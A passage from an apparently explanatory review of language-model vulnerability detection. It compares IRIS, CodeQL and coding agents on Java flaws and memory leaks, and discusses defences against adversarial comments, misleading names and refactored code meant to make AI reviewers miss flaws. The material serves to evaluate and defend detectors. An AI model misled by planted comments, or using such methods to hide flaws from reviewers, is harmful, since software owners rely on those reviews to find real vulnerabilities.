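Even on this favourable benchmark, hints beat two reviews by only nine cases. Some of the benefit of two reviews may come from giving the model a second chance. Thornton didn't test this by having the model review the same commented file twice. By one measure, the sceptical prompt did nearly as well as hints, recovering 43% of the misses with adversarial comments, compared with 47% for hints. These percentages come from different sets of misses, so they don't show which defence is better, but the prompt needs neither an analyser nor a second review.

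### Dividing the work with a static analyser

*IRIS* (2024) uses a language model to help a static analyser. To trace untrusted data through a large project, the analyser needs lists of the functions that bring in such data and the functions that shouldn't receive it. People usually write these lists by hand. In IRIS, the model writes them for each project, CodeQL traces the paths between the functions, and the model then removes the paths it classes as false alarms. Of 120 real Java flaws, CodeQL alone found 27, while IRIS with GPT-4 found 55. IRIS's average share of false reports was also five percentage points lower.

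In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) independently tested IRIS against other detectors. The table sums their results across the four types of Java flaw that IRIS covered, which together included 105 known flaws.

| Detector | Known flaws found | Reports counted | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 17 | 211 | 8% |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 43 | 801 | 5% |
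| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 33 | 443 | 7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 60 | 117 | 51% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 275 | 30% |

IRIS again found about twice as many flaws as CodeQL, or somewhat more, depending on the model. But the two general-purpose agents found many more than IRIS and made fewer false reports, without a specialised analysis procedure. IRIS found fewer flaws with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4, so its fixed procedure may prevent it from benefiting from a stronger model. However, the agents could have had an unfair advantage, because the flaws were public before the training data of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 ended and the models may have remembered some of them.

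False alarms remained a serious problem on current Java projects. Among the sampled reports, 97.8% of those from IRIS with GPT-4 were false, compared with 81.8% from Claude Code and 31.8% from Codex, which made only 22 reports in total. But Codex also judged most of the reports, including its own. People checked 621 of its judgements and agreed with about 94%.

Static analysis did have a clear advantage on longer files. The agents tended to miss flaws in them, while IRIS was largely unaffected because CodeQL had already reduced the project to a set of paths. The same approach could help with very large files like those in Cloudflare's test.

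Li, Jiang and colleagues also ran a better test of whether extra information helps a detector. For 50 memory leaks in C and C++ projects, they told each detector which of the project's own functions reserve memory and which release it. Unlike Thornton's hints, this information didn't reveal where the flaw was.

| Detector | Leaks found without the list | Leaks found with the list |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 3 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
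| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 34 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 40 of 50 | 48 of 50 |

The researchers supplied complete and accurate lists, so a team that has to make its own would probably gain less. Still, the result is good evidence that detectors miss flaws because they lack facts about the project, and that people or other tools can supply some of those facts.

Specialised systems can be expensive and slow. In the same study, one scan of a single project cost $1,247.66, and the slowest scan took more than three days.

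Researchers disagree about how much of the analysis to give the model. *vEcho* (2026), which describes a rival system, criticises IRIS for being able to check only paths that CodeQL has already traced. One alternative is to have the model write new search rules for the analyser. *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025) tested this on 132 Java flaws and found that such rules and IRIS's lists of functions complemented each other. But *Less Is More* (2026) reports that QLCoder, an agent that writes complete CodeQL queries, did worse when it could compile and run them without restriction, because it overused that ability.

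These studies of combined systems show that static analysis can help a model find ordinary flaws. None of them tested adversarial comments or deliberate obfuscation, so they don't show how well the combination resists an attacker.

### Problems that comment handling can't solve

Deleting or distrusting comments does not protect a detector against misleading names or rewritten code. An automatic formatter can undo layout changes but not reorganised control flow. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, telling the model what kind of change to expect did little against ordinary refactoring.

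Tests that run the program have an advantage against these attacks, because an input that triggered the flaw before a behaviour-preserving change should still trigger it afterwards. Finding that input is difficult, but a team that already has a test for an old flaw can at least detect its return, however the new code is written or commented.

To detect race conditions, defenders need a dynamic race detector and a test that runs both pieces of conflicting code. A model can suggest which pieces to test together, as Claude Opus 4.6 did for the flaw in Linux's bonding driver.

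A record of what the program did can help a model find authorisation flaws that it overlooks in the code. Rahman and Sakib gave the same models either the bridge's source code or a record of one user's session, but never both at once. In the flawed version, anyone could take over as administrator by naming the current administrator's account, without that person's signature. No configuration identified this flaw in more than 15 of 100 reviews of the uncommented source code, but five of the six did so in at least 96 of 100 reviews of the record of an attack.

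However, the models raised almost as many alarms about legitimate changes of administrator. The records didn't show who had signed each request, so an attack and an authorised change looked much the same. Adding the signatures might have fixed this case, but when the access rule is unwritten, someone who knows the application has to supply it. Human reviewers can also miss flaws. Rahman and Sakib cite research in which developers had difficulty identifying all the relevant ones. A reviewer could also believe a false comment.
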